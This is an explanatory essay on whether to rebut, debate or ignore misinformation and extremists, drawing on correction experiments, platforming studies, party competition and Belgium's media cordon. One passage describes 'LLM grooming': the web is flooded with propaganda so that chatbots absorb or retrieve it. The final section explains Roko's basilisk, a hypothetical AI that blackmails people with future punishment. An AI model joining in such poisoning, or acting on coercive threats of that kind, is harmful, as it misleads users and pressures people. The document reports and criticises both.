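Warning students about false balance protected their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments that tested it, but protected their general attitude in only one. The warning was less effective than a good reply. In the third experiment, leaving the other factors aside, the rebuttal accounted for about 13% of the variation in how much intentions changed, and the warning for about 2%. But the warning was very general, describing false balance and leaving students to decide whether the coming discussion was an example.

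The warning seemed to work equally well whether or not an advocate replied. A broadcaster could therefore show one before the programme to protect the audience a little if an expert refuses to appear, though a host who thinks the denier has a point is unlikely to agree. The sample consisted of university students, and the researchers think less educated viewers might respond less to the warning.

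Van der Linden would put more effort into reaching people before they encounter misinformation. He told Scientific American that a rebuttal is "an effective second line of defense", but that it comes after the claim and leaves some of the harm in place. He and his colleagues had studied more than 14,000 players of Bad News, an online game that teaches how misinformation works, and found that playing it can make people less susceptible to fake news.

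### Questions that only one side has answered

Dysomeria was a fictitious disease, so everything the participants knew about it came from a short introduction and the discussion itself. But Rogan's listeners had been hearing about vaccines and autism for many years. They had more information to weigh against Kennedy's claims, and many had already made up their minds, so one more unanswered interview probably changed their views less than Miller changed those of the participants.

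Outside the laboratory, the nearest thing to dysomeria is a data void, a search topic with little reliable material. People who write about it don't have to be more convincing than an expert, because no expert appears in the results. Silence therefore does the most harm on obscure questions, which experts have the least reason to write about.

Many people now put such questions to chatbots instead of search engines. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the research organisation ISD Germany, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be using data voids to influence what chatbots say. The tactic, known as "LLM grooming" after the large language models (LLMs) that underlie chatbots, is to fill the web with false claims in the hope that the models will learn them in training or find them when they search.

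In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in 33% of their answers. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) then put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

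Alyukov and colleagues conclude that such references reflect gaps in the available information and that there is little evidence of grooming. On this account, a chatbot cites a propaganda site because hardly anyone else has written about the question. The study was small, and they call it preliminary. Its figures aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's because the two tests used different prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

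Lawfare gives more weight to deliberate manipulation. It argues that some chatbot errors are accidental, because false stories pass through so many websites that they appear in ordinary search results, while others come from direct attempts to corrupt the systems. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist who floods the web will have most success on a question nobody else has answered, and an unanswered question does little harm until somebody publishes a false answer.

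Whichever explanation is right, an expert can give the chatbot something better to cite by writing a reliable page on the question, without appearing alongside an opponent. In an article for UTS (2025), an Australian university, a writer tried two of the false claims that NewsGuard had used: that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, and that President Zelenskyy had banned Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed them and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls this test anecdotal, but it shows the advantage of a written reply, since the fact-checkers had to answer each claim only once. That advantage depends on someone noticing the claim early enough to answer it.

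## Whether a reply spreads the idea or makes it look respectable

A reply could help the idea it attacks by bringing it to more people, by making it familiar enough to seem true, or by making the person who holds it look respectable. Fact-checkers who answer a rumour early, for example, will introduce it to some people who had never heard it. These effects can occur separately. An article that denies a famous myth may make it more familiar even if every reader already knew it. A scientist who shares a stage with a well-known crank may raise the crank's standing without spreading the crank's ideas to anyone new.

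### More people hear it

For *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) interviewed 50 reporters and others who knew the news media well about coverage of internet trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists around the 2016 US presidential election. All the reporters acknowledged that publicising such material could do harm. Most were deeply worried about publicising it, and just as many were deeply worried about not publicising it. They would list the dangers of coverage and then immediately list the dangers of doing nothing.

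They said coverage made fringe figures more visible and influential, and encouraged others to copy their tactics. But if a careful reporter left a story alone, a careless one might cover it first, or worse information might take its place. Phillips lists among the costs of silence that it "cedes cultural territory to bigots and manipulators", which is the ceding argument, made here by people who had seen coverage do harm.

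The interviews also help explain how one reply can turn into many. Editors expect reporters to cover what other outlets are covering, and whatever provokes the most reaction brings in the most traffic. Some reporters, especially freelancers and beginners, must produce so many stories that they rush. Trolls then harass the reporters, and other outlets cover the harassment, which spreads the trolls' messages further. A reporter who considers only their own readers will therefore underestimate how many people a story might reach.

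Interviews can show what reporters feared and what pressures they worked under, but not how many people first heard of an idea through critical coverage or how many would have come across it anyway. Phillips writes that white-nationalist ideas moved from the margins of American culture to its centre within a few months, while the press covered them constantly. But Trump was running for president at the time, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the coverage contributed.

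Her main practical advice is to ask whether a story has passed a "tipping point", meaning it has spread beyond the group that started it. Reporters should leave a meme alone if only its inventors are sharing it. For false claims, one of her interviewees added other questions, such as whether readers would learn something from the debunking and whether they could do anything about the falsehood. If the answer to every question is no, the story isn't worth reporting yet.

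Some campaigners depend on journalists to get them past that point. boyd argues that a phrase like "crisis actor" doesn't spread naturally by word of mouth, even on social media. Its promoters therefore used fake accounts to ask journalists whether there was any truth in it, hoping for a denial. She thinks the danger is greatest on YouTube, which has less material on most subjects than the rest of the web, so a planted video quickly rises to the top of the results. She bases this on particular cases and doesn't measure how much the denials helped the phrase spread.

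In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, Phillips (2024) reconsidered her advice. Millions of people now get their information from platforms such as TikTok, so what journalists choose to cover shapes public discussion less than it did. She also thinks some outlets learned the lesson about amplification "a little too well". They stopped reporting much of what Trump said, particularly on Truth Social, his own network. As a result, people who didn't follow him closely knew less about what he was still telling his supporters.

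The people Phillips has in mind heard neither side, so they weren't persuaded of anything, but they also didn't know there was something to object to. The argument that silence cedes the debate leaves out this drawback. Phillips doesn't estimate how many such people there are, and she noted that she wrote the essay before the upheavals of summer 2024, which made political news hard to avoid.

### Repetition makes it feel true

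Even people who have already heard a claim might believe it more after hearing it again. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the first demonstration, volunteers rated how true trivia statements were over several sessions. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts that they rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

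The usual explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to take in. They notice the ease but not its cause, and treat the ease as a sign that the statement is true. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, printing a claim in a more readable colour can have the same effect.

The effect is small but well established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimates it at 0.37 standard deviations, after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of comparable new ones. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite earlier research that found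 the effect for highly implausible statements, for statements that contradicted what people already knew, and after a month's delay.

However, the effect appears reliably only when people judge repeated and new statements side by side, according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*. Someone considering a single claim has no new one to compare it with, so the laboratory figure may overstate the effect outside the laboratory.

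A correction usually has to repeat the claim, so psychologists worried that correcting a myth might do more harm than good. Much of this worry came from an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people remembered many of the myths as facts and thought less of the vaccine than people who hadn't seen the flyer. Because of evidence like this, several researchers advised educators and journalists to avoid repeating a myth while correcting it.

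### Corrections shown to people who had never met the claim

In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested the situation in which a correction seemed most likely to backfire. They chose 12 obscure claims. Half were true, such as the claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some of their American participants saw only fact-checks, while others saw neither the claims nor the fact-checks. Each fact-check repeated a claim with a green tick and "TRUE" or a red cross and "FALSE". It gave no reasons, because reasons would have made the correction easier to remember.

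A week later, participants rated statements that would make sense only if a claim were true. The researchers used these indirect questions as their main measure because asking about a claim directly would repeat it. They asked the direct questions afterwards. Both scales ran from 0 to 10. In the third experiment, participants also had to memorise a pattern of dots while reading the fact-checks. The table gives the results for the false claims.

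| Experiment | Saw nothing (indirect measure) | Saw only the correction (indirect measure) | Difference | Difference in direct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 | +0.34 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| 3, easy pattern | 5.11 | 4.74 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| 3, hard pattern | 5.11 | 5.08 | −0.03 | −0.36 |

The first experiment showed a small backfire on the indirect measure. The second repeated it with more people and found none, and in the third the correction slightly reduced false beliefs when the memory task was easy. The combined results on the indirect measure, from 1,718 participants, were about nine times more likely if corrections made no difference than if they did. Ecker and colleagues concluded that the advice never to repeat a myth was unwarranted, although two of the three researchers had helped give that advice in 2012.

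The second experiment also shows that a bare correction helps people who are new to a claim only briefly. Immediately after reading it, they scored 3.65, well below the 5.01 of people who had seen nothing, but the benefit disappeared within a week. People who had seen the claim before reading the correction still benefited after a week, scoring 4.98 compared with 5.51 for people who saw the claim and no correction.

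These figures give a rough idea of when a correction is worth publishing. In the first and most worrying experiment, the correction raised newcomers' scores by 0.34 and lowered those of people who had already seen the claim by 0.27, though the drop could have been due to chance. By those numbers, a correction does more harm than good if it reaches more than about 80 newcomers for every 100 people who already know the claim. By the second experiment's numbers, it does no harm however many newcomers it reaches. The tipping-point test is therefore a sensible precaution, but the harm to belief it guards against probably doesn't happen.

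The effects of fact-checks lasted longer when they confirmed true claims than when they denied false ones. On the indirect measure, about a third of the effect of confirmations remained after a week, compared with almost none for corrections. The researchers' explanation is that people believe a confirmed claim both because it is familiar and because they remember that somebody confirmed it. With a false claim, familiarity works against the memory of the correction.

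A comparison that Ecker and colleagues cite counts against Lepoutre's advice to assert a truth rather than deny a falsehood, even though the previous point might seem to support it. Another team tried several ways of correcting myths about the flu vaccine. People did best when they saw myths and facts side by side and worst when they saw the facts alone. Naming the myth probably helps people connect it with its correction.

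### Corrections that readers distrust

A bare "FALSE" label makes it obvious that somebody has made the claim. Other researchers wondered whether denying something nobody had suggested was riskier. If a story mentions that a car "was not blue", for example, readers may ask themselves why the writer brought it up. In one experiment, such denials made people more likely to rely on the false detail, though the effect wasn't statistically significant in a second experiment with more varied stories.

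Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested this with more realistic news reports. In one, a football club drops its star player before an important match, and the chairman says the reason isn't a failed drug test. Some readers saw this denial without any earlier mention of drugs. In the first experiment, it didn't make them significantly more likely to blame drugs.

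The second experiment had 604 participants and left out the football story because the researchers suspected readers might not believe the chairman. Denials immediately reduced reliance on the false explanation by 0.48 standard deviations, but made practically no difference after a week. In a third experiment, the researchers chose stories in which readers would distrust the denial, and found mixed evidence that such denials could backfire.

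That result fits everyday experience. A chairman has an obvious reason to deny that his player took drugs, so his denial may be the first hint that something is wrong. A drug company that issues an unprompted statement about a side effect risks raising the same suspicion, while an independent scientist who says the same thing is less likely to raise it. But Phillips warns that many American conservatives take the word "disinformation" as a sign that the speaker is a liberal who wants to exclude them. With such readers, even an independent scientist might do better to avoid the word and explain what is wrong with the claim.

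Vaccine myths are a less demanding test because people have usually heard them before. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) tried and failed to reproduce a backfire effect that an earlier team had reported with such myths. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* summarises a literature review which concluded that these effects aren't robust and often result from poor study design, such as unreliable questions or the lack of a control group.

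Repeating an opponent's framing of a subject is still risky. Ecker and colleagues give the example of an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax". Listeners may believe the official and still start to think of climate policy as a matter of taxes. The experiments measured belief in particular claims, so they couldn't detect this effect. Ecker and colleagues suspect that repeating the framing does more damage than repeating the false claim.

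### The holder looks like a serious party

Levy argued that a rebuttal can't undo the credibility a speaker gains from being invited. *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (Bolet and Foos, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on the effects of an invitation, although it wasn't designed to test his argument. The study used two interviews that Sky News broadcast in 2018. In Australia the guest was Blair Cottrell, former leader of the United Patriots Front, who warned of "African gangs" and wanted to choose immigrants by culture. In Britain it was Tommy Robinson, co-founder of the English Defence League, who linked refugees with terrorism and rape.

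Representative samples of about 5,000 Australian and 5,500 British adults listened to a recording of about two minutes, either an interview or a weather report. An announcer said the recording came from either Sky News or a YouTube channel. The Australian interviewer had hardly challenged Cottrell, but the British one had asked Robinson for his sources and told him that stopping the building of mosques would violate freedom of worship. Bolet and Foos therefore made two versions of the British interview, one with these challenges and one without.

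Afterwards, listeners said how far they agreed with the guest's statements, what percentage of the country they thought agreed, and whether he was respectable. These are the approximate British results, with agreement scored from 0 to 100.

| | Weather report | Unchallenged interview | Challenged interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Robinson's statements | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| Share of the public thought to agree | 34% | 40% | 36% |
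| Listeners who found him respectable | 36–37% | 34% | 27% |
| Listeners who found him not respectable | 44–45% | 60% | 67–68% |

An unchallenged interview made people agree more with Robinson even though they thought less of him. They were also almost 60 percentage points more likely to identify him as far right than people who heard the weather report. Many people who dislike a speaker evidently still absorb some of what he says, so a broadcaster can't rely on an extremist to discredit himself.

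The interviewer's challenges completely removed the effect on agreement. But agreement didn't fall below the level among people who heard the weather report, so the critical interview was no better at reducing agreement than no interview. Bolet and Foos describe this as fighting the ideas "to a draw". Compared with the weather report, the critical interview still raised the perceived popularity of Robinson's views by two percentage points, an increase that was narrowly statistically significant.

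In Australia, the unchallenged interview, a couple of minutes of friendly questions, raised agreement by 3 or 4 points and the estimate of public support by 2 or 3. It had a far larger effect on Cottrell's reputation. Few Australians had heard of him, and among those who heard the weather report instead, about 87% had no opinion about whether he was respectable and only about 10% said he was. Among those who heard the interview, about half said he was respectable and roughly a third said he wasn't.

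These results support only part of Levy's argument. The interviewer's challenges removed about two-thirds of the increase in Robinson's apparent popularity, leaving about a third in place. But Levy is concerned with a speaker's credibility, and both interviews hurt Robinson's reputation. Levy also thinks a more prestigious venue gives a speaker more credibility. Listeners trusted Sky News more than the YouTube channel, but the source made no difference to how much they agreed with the views or how popular they thought the views were. The announcer mentioned the source only at the beginning and end, so some listeners may have paid it little attention.

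It's also unclear whether the invitation contributed to the remaining two points. People may assume that a view is common simply because they have just heard somebody express it. To test this, researchers would need a group that heard Robinson's statements without any sign that a broadcaster had chosen him. Thompson and Sengul, in *The platforming is the point*, criticise interviews with Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, but two case studies can't separate the effect of an invitation from the effect of hearing the view.

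Nobody knows how long the effects last, because Bolet and Foos corrected the false claims as soon as listeners had answered the questions. They estimate that the Cottrell broadcast, with about 50,000 viewers, moved around 2,000 people to the right. To get that figure, they treat an average rise of four points on a scale as if 4% of viewers had changed their minds. The same average could come from many more people each moving slightly.

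### Choosing a reply that carries less risk

A written correction that people find by searching for the claim seems the safest reply. Most of its readers have already seen the claim, so the correction does little to spread it, and such readers benefited most in Ecker and colleagues' second experiment. It also doesn't involve inviting the other side to take part. It depends mainly on readers trusting the writer, who may have to publish it again as people forget.

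A front-page denial of an obscure claim reaches many more people who are new to it. On average they will probably believe the claim no more than before, but rare and serious effects can be missed in an average. The groups in Ecker and colleagues' experiments had between about 80 and 150 people each, too few to show whether one reader in a thousand would go on to join an extremist group. When the New York World printed the Klan's application form, a small minority of readers sent it in. Editors therefore have more reason for caution with a movement that is looking for recruits or attention than with a mistaken belief about vaccines.

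An interview exposes its audience to the guest's own case, so the interviewer has to challenge him effectively just to keep opinion from shifting his way. The risk of winning the guest support is probably greatest with someone like Cottrell, whom few people have heard of. But Bolet and Foos tested critical questions only on Robinson, who was already well known and widely disliked, so we can't tell whether such questions would have stopped Cottrell from gaining admirers.

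Kennedy was well known before anyone invited Hotez to debate him, so in this respect he is more like Robinson. But a journalist who questions a guest is doing a routine job, whereas a leading scientist who agrees to a debate may suggest that the question is open. None of these experiments tested that, but researchers could play listeners the same guest alone, with a critical journalist and with an eminent opponent, and tell another group only that the debate had taken place. The last group would matter most for Levy's argument, because many more people hear about a famous debate than listen to it.

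## What happens when some refuse and their rivals do not

A broadcaster may refuse to interview a little-known extremist for fear of making him look respectable, but a competitor may interview him anyway. The second premise of the ceding argument is that somebody will. If nearly everyone with an audience refused, that premise would be false, and the idea might get little attention. But refusal is a collective action problem, because everybody would be better off if they all refused, while each can gain by engaging.

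### Why somebody breaks ranks

Suppose two broadcasters, A and B, both think an extremist does harm. Interviewing him gains a broadcaster 3 points in extra viewers if its rival refuses, and 1 point if both interview him. Each counts his publicity as a loss of 2 points, whoever provides it. The table shows each broadcaster's total under these invented numbers, with A's first.

| | B ignores him | B interviews him |
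|---|---|---|
| A ignores him | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| A interviews him | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B ignores him, A gets 1 by interviewing him and 0 by ignoring him. If B interviews him, A loses 1 by interviewing him too and 2 by ignoring him. So A does better to interview him whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore interview him and get −1 each, when they would each have got 0 if both had ignored him.

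If an exclusive interview is worth only 1.5 points, neither broadcaster wants to go first, because it would lose half a point, but each would still follow the other. Each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so "someone else will speak" can come true merely because everyone believes it. The reporters Phillips interviewed were in something like this position, because they feared that a careless colleague would take any story they left alone.

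A penalty can also keep both broadcasters from giving the interview. With the original numbers, if a broadcaster lost more than 1 point for giving it, through a fine or the contempt of colleagues, that broadcaster would do better to refuse whatever the other did.

An agreement to refuse is harder to keep in a larger group. If 20 outlets each have a 95% chance of keeping to it, independently of one another, the chance that all 20 do is only about 36%. A boycott can be useful without being complete, since a defector with a small audience reaches few people. But others may follow the defector, as the national media did after bloggers covered Terry Jones. All of this assumes that the hosts think the guest is harmful. A host who likes the guest loses nothing by giving him publicity, and isn't bound by any agreement among the guest's opponents.

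### How large parties treat small ones

Elections provide some evidence from outside the laboratory, because established parties have to decide how to treat new ones, and the results show how the new ones fared. In *Competition Between Unequals*, Meguid (2005) analysed votes for green and radical-right parties, which she calls niche parties, in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-García (2026), in *When everyone talks about migration*, summarise the three responses she distinguishes. A dismissive large party avoids the niche party's issue, an adversarial one argues for the opposite position, and an accommodative one moves towards the niche party's position.

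Being dismissive is the closest of these to refusing. Meguid thinks large parties affect a niche party's vote by changing how important its issue seems and which party voters associate with it, as well as by changing their own policies. If the large parties ignore immigration, voters may think it matters less. If one of them attacks an anti-immigration party every week, the issue stays prominent and voters associate it with that party. She found that a model including these tactics explained the niche parties' successes and failures better than electoral rules, social conditions or policy positions alone.

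An article in Social Europe describes a weakness of dismissal in terms close to the ceding argument. Ignoring an issue makes sense only if the issue is minor or passing and the new party is likely to fade. Otherwise the new party comes to own the issue and wins the voters who care about it most.

Meguid's theory also implies that a large party can't control a niche party's vote alone, because the niche party's distant competitors affect it as well as its nearest one. If a conservative party says nothing about an anti-immigration party while the social democrats denounce it daily, the conservatives' silence won't keep it obscure. The social democrats may even want to draw attention to the new party, since it will probably take more votes from the conservatives than from them. In *Party Competition between Unequals* (2008), Meguid argues that British and French parties deliberately manipulated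 niche-party votes to gain on their main opponent.

The University of Rochester's summary of the book, *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), gives an American example. In the 2000 presidential election, most of the votes for the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, came from people who would otherwise have leaned Democratic, and the Republican Leadership Council paid for television advertisements praising his environmental record. According to the summary, this tipped the election to the Republicans, though that is hard to establish in such a close contest. The advertisements do show that a rival may publicise an idea without believing it or even wanting the audience it attracts. Unlike the two broadcasters, two parties competing for the same office may not agree that publicity for an extremist is bad.

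Large parties can do more when they both respond in the same way. The British Greens won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European elections. Labour and the Conservatives both tried to look greener, Labour eventually took over the issue, and the Greens declined. Voters often use European elections to protest, so some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. Labour offered the Greens' voters much of what they wanted, which is different from ignoring or rebutting the Greens. This approach works when a party's supporters have a reasonable demand. A vaccine scientist can't compromise with Kennedy on whether vaccines cause autism, although she could support better monitoring of side effects.

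### Copying a party and shutting it out

Later research casts doubt on whether accommodation works against the radical right. In *Does accommodation work?*, Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022) examined 108 elections in 12 Western European countries between 1976 and 2017. They used election manifestos to measure how far each mainstream party moved towards restrictive positions on immigration, and compared these moves with changes in the radical right's vote. On average, the moves made almost no difference to that vote.

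Krause and colleagues also used surveys from 70 elections to see which voters had switched. When a mainstream party moved right, more people left it for the radical right and more came back. More left than came back, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Since the 1970s the radical right has become an established competitor in many countries, and accommodation did worst against established parties. Meguid had expected it to work best when a challenger was new. They found one result that supported her, among radical-right parties that hadn't yet broken through, but it disappeared when they changed the measure or looked at individual voters.

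None of this evidence comes from experiments, so causation may run the other way. A party may harden its policy because it expects to lose voters to the radical right. Krause and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they found much the same pattern when they checked whether shifts in public opinion on immigration could explain their results. Cohen told the University of Mannheim that the radical right has been relatively immune to everything established parties have tried, and that moderate parties probably copy it because they don't know what else to do.

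Schwörer and colleagues looked only at elections in which immigration and terrorism already worried a large part of the public, since a tougher policy should help mainstream parties most there. They compared 37 mainstream parties in 14 elections. Parties that didn't move right avoided considerable losses to the radical right, while some that did move right suffered them. With so few parties, the findings can depend on a single judgement. For example, every centre-right party with considerable losses had moved right, but only if the British Conservatives' Euroscepticism in 2015 counts as a move right. Schwörer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Thesen, which found instead that accommodating the radical right was associated with smaller radical-right gains, once he took account of how visible immigration and the radical right were in the news.

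These studies offer only indirect evidence on whether to refuse, because the parties that don't move right can include both those that ignore the radical right and those that attack it every day. The studies do count against a third option, conceding part of an opponent's case.

Researchers have also studied ostracism, which the CUNY Graduate Center describes as systematically refusing to cooperate politically with a party. It differs from refusing to reply, because politicians can rule out a coalition with a party and still debate it on television. In his doctoral thesis, van Spanje found that anti-immigration parties generally lost votes when other parties ostracised them, except those that already had seats in a parliament where the opposition has a lot of influence. Those parties could still affect policy, so their supporters had less reason to leave.

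van Spanje and Weber (2019), in *Does ostracism affect party support?*, tested the idea in an experiment within a survey of a representative Dutch sample. They expected ostracism to cost a party support when voters thought it could achieve a lot in government, because shutting it out makes a vote for it less useful. They expected the reverse when a vote for the party mainly sends a signal from opposition. The results supported both predictions, and they call ostracism a "double-edged strategy". Someone who votes to annoy the establishment may be pleased to see the establishment refuse to deal with his party, much as Levy's critics feared that a speaker could profit from losing a platform.

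Researchers disagree about whether parties should combine copying a rival's policies with ostracising it. *How established parties reduce other parties' electoral support* covers 296 election results of 28 parties between 1944 and 2011, and reports that copying a party's policies reduces its vote only if its largest established competitor also refuses to work with it. But Krause and colleagues found that mainstream parties that copied the radical right won back more voters when they hadn't ruled out working with it. The first study covers an earlier period and includes communist parties, which may explain some of the difference.

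### Belgium's two media systems

French-speaking Belgium comes closer than almost anywhere else to having everyone refuse to engage with the far right. Belgium's Dutch and French speakers have separate parties and media but vote under the same federal electoral rules. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, the far-right party now called Vlaams Belang won over 10% of the vote in 1991. In Wallonia, the French-speaking south, no comparable party has lasted. To find out why, de Jonge (2020) interviewed journalists and party leaders in both regions for *The Curious Case of Belgium*.

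Belgian parties get seats on the boards of public broadcasters in proportion to their votes, so the 1991 election result put Vlaams Belang on the board of the Flemish broadcaster. Its French-speaking counterpart, RTBF, drew up guidelines to prevent the same thing, barring extremists from debates and live broadcasts. When RTBF applied them to the Belgian National Front in 1994, the party sued and won most of the cases because RTBF couldn't prove that the party was racist. RTBF then began searching suspect parties' publications for evidence before each election. In 1999 Belgium's Council of State confirmed that RTBF could exclude parties it considered undemocratic. The broadcasting regulator later made the ban on live access binding during election campaigns, and most editors follow it all year.

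Under the rule, each broadcaster faces the kind of penalty that would have kept A and B silent. De Jonge also found strong solidarity among journalists, including those at private outlets and newspapers that the rule doesn't cover. Broadcasters can still report on the far right if they put its claims in context. According to IPS Journal, RTBF delayed its broadcast of Donald Trump's inauguration by two minutes so that its journalists could check and explain his speech. In that respect, the rule is closer to Hotez's refusal of a live debate than to complete silence.

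Flemish parties agreed not to cooperate with Vlaams Belang only after it had made gains in local elections. Barely 40 days after they signed, the chairman of the People's Union, another Flemish nationalist party, called the pact absurd and said it would give Vlaams Belang too much publicity. The Flemish media never had a formal agreement to exclude the party. In 2003 the editor of the newspaper *De Standaard* listed reasons to vote for or against each major party but wrote that there was no valid reason to vote for this one. A year later, after a conviction for racism led the party to change its name, he argued that excluding it was no longer necessary. His newspaper printed an article by one of its leaders, which gave other newspapers an incentive to do the same.

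De Jonge concludes that the refusal worked in Wallonia because it began early and had no exceptions. Her figures rule out some simple alternative explanations.

| | French-speaking south | Flanders |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign residents, 2019 | 11.4% | 10% |
| Unemployment, 2019 | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Vote for traditional parties, 2019 | 60% | Under 40% |

Immigration and unemployment, which people often blame for far-right success, were both higher in Wallonia than in Flanders. Surveys found that Walloons and Flemings had similar views on immigrants, and that Walloons were if anything more hostile to Islam. So Wallonia had an audience for a far-right party.

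However, the regions differ in several other ways that could explain the result:

- Vlaams Belang grew out of the Flemish independence movement, which supplied an organisation and trained people. The National Front had no such movement behind it and split more than 30 times.
- The Walloon Socialist Party stayed on the economic left and kept close ties with unions and local associations. Flemish social democrats moved to the centre, and nearly a fifth of Vlaams Belang's voters in its first breakthrough came from them.
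- The Walloon Socialists recruited popular outsiders who might have led a protest party, such as José Happart, a farmer's son who campaigned for French speakers in a disputed district.
- Wallonia's earlier immigrants, mostly Italians, joined its trade unions, while the Moroccans and Turks who came to Flanders from the 1960s were more isolated.

The timing of Vlaams Belang's results in Flanders also fits the media explanation poorly. The party peaked at 24% in 2004, after years when editors mostly opposed it. As the press became more welcoming, its vote fell to under 6% in 2014, before recovering to 18.5% in 2019. Several journalists told de Jonge that excluding the party had become unsustainable because it had grown so fast, so it gained access to the media partly because it was already successful. Walloon broadcasters may likewise find refusal easy because they have only had to refuse small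 parties.

The failure of a more recent party makes the cordon look more effective. Chez Nous, founded in 2021 with help from far-right parties in Flanders, France and the Netherlands, became the most popular Walloon party on social media but won no seats in 2024 and disbanded the next year, according to IPS Journal. This is some evidence that a broadcasting ban can still matter when a party has other ways to reach people. But its online followers may not have been local voters, and it faced the same strong Socialists as its predecessors. New Lines Magazine's *How Belgium Elected Its Most Right-Wing Government* (2025) also reports growing anti-immigrant feeling and support for right-wing populists in Wallonia, so keeping a party off live television may do little to keep its ideas out of politics.

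Belgium shows that nearly everyone can refuse, and keep refusing for decades. But the Belgian comparison can't separate the effects of the refusal from those of the Socialists' actions. Even people who credit the refusal doubt that other countries could copy it once a far-right party is established, because by then each broadcaster has more to gain from an interview and would offend more viewers by refusing one.

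### The quarrel over Nick Fuentes

American podcasters have no such rule. In autumn 2025 Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News host, held a friendly interview with Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist with a large following among young men. Other conservatives then argued about how people who despise Fuentes should respond.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Nick Fuentes can’t be canceled, he must be conquered by debate*, the Fox News host Mark Levin wanted to shut Fuentes out. The article disagreed. It pointed out that Fuentes had built his audience on his own podcast, without help from Carlson or the cable networks, and argued that ignoring him now would only support his story of a frightened establishment. It suggested asking him, for example, how he accounts for the testimony of guards as well as survivors at Auschwitz. Fuentes's rise shows that exclusion from television didn't keep him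 obscure, but not how many followers he would have had if television had welcomed him.

The Jewish Journal's *We Can't Fight Antisemitism By Killing Free Speech* (2025) argues that Carlson was free to interview Fuentes but failed his audience by never challenging him. Its model is William F. Buckley Jr., who confronted segregationists and revolutionaries on his programme *Firing Line*. The article treats refusal as a form of censorship, although a host who declines to invite Fuentes does not stop him from running his own podcast.

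The critics who wanted a tougher interview can cite the Robinson experiment, in which the interviewer's challenges stopped listeners from moving towards the guest. Levin could reply that listeners who heard no interview didn't move either. But his approach depends on other hosts also refusing, which Carlson had not done. Others may not refuse either because, as the Jewish Journal explains, uncritical conversations with extremists bring podcasters larger audiences and more money. The same incentive also hinders the Journal's own proposal, because a guest who can choose a host like Carlson has little reason to choose one like Buckley.

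## Ideas about AI thought harmful to repeat

Some people who write about AI have worried that certain ideas might do harm simply by spreading, whereas the worry with Fuentes was about giving him an audience. One such idea was a threat of torment that might apply to anyone who understood it. Another was a story about an AI race with China, which might start that race if repeated. More recently, researchers have asked whether AI systems learn to misbehave from accounts of misbehaving AI.

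### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI designed to do as much good as possible. Such an AI would want people to have built it sooner, so it might decide to punish anyone who had known it could exist and hadn't given all their spare money to help build it. It would have no reason to punish people who had never thought about it, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know of it. Hearing the argument would therefore put you in danger. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

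The AI couldn't change what people had already done, so the threat depended on an unusual theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had proposed. Suppose you play a game against an exact copy of yourself, and each of you can cooperate or cheat. Under standard theory, you should cheat, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. Under Yudkowsky's theory, you should cooperate, because your copy will make the same choice you do. Roko thought a future AI and a person who could predict its behaviour might be linked in a similar way, so that a future punishment could affect a present decision.

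The threat probably fails, for several reasons. By the time the AI exists, people will already have donated or not, so torturing them would waste resources. Even on Yudkowsky's theory, you would need to know in detail how the AI reasons before its choices could affect yours, and nobody knows that about a machine that doesn't exist. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat but it never followed through, which is a reason not to believe the threat.

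Blackmail is also worthwhile only if enough people give in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gains 10 points for each person who gives in and loses 1 for each person it punishes for refusing. It then gains overall only if more than one person in 11 gives in. If everyone has a policy of ignoring blackmail, the AI loses by threatening anybody.

Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. Other users promptly rejected it, according to Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later post on the same site. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and the discussion, and banned the subject for several years. Roko had said that someone at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to spare other people those nightmares. He also told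 readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive to follow through.

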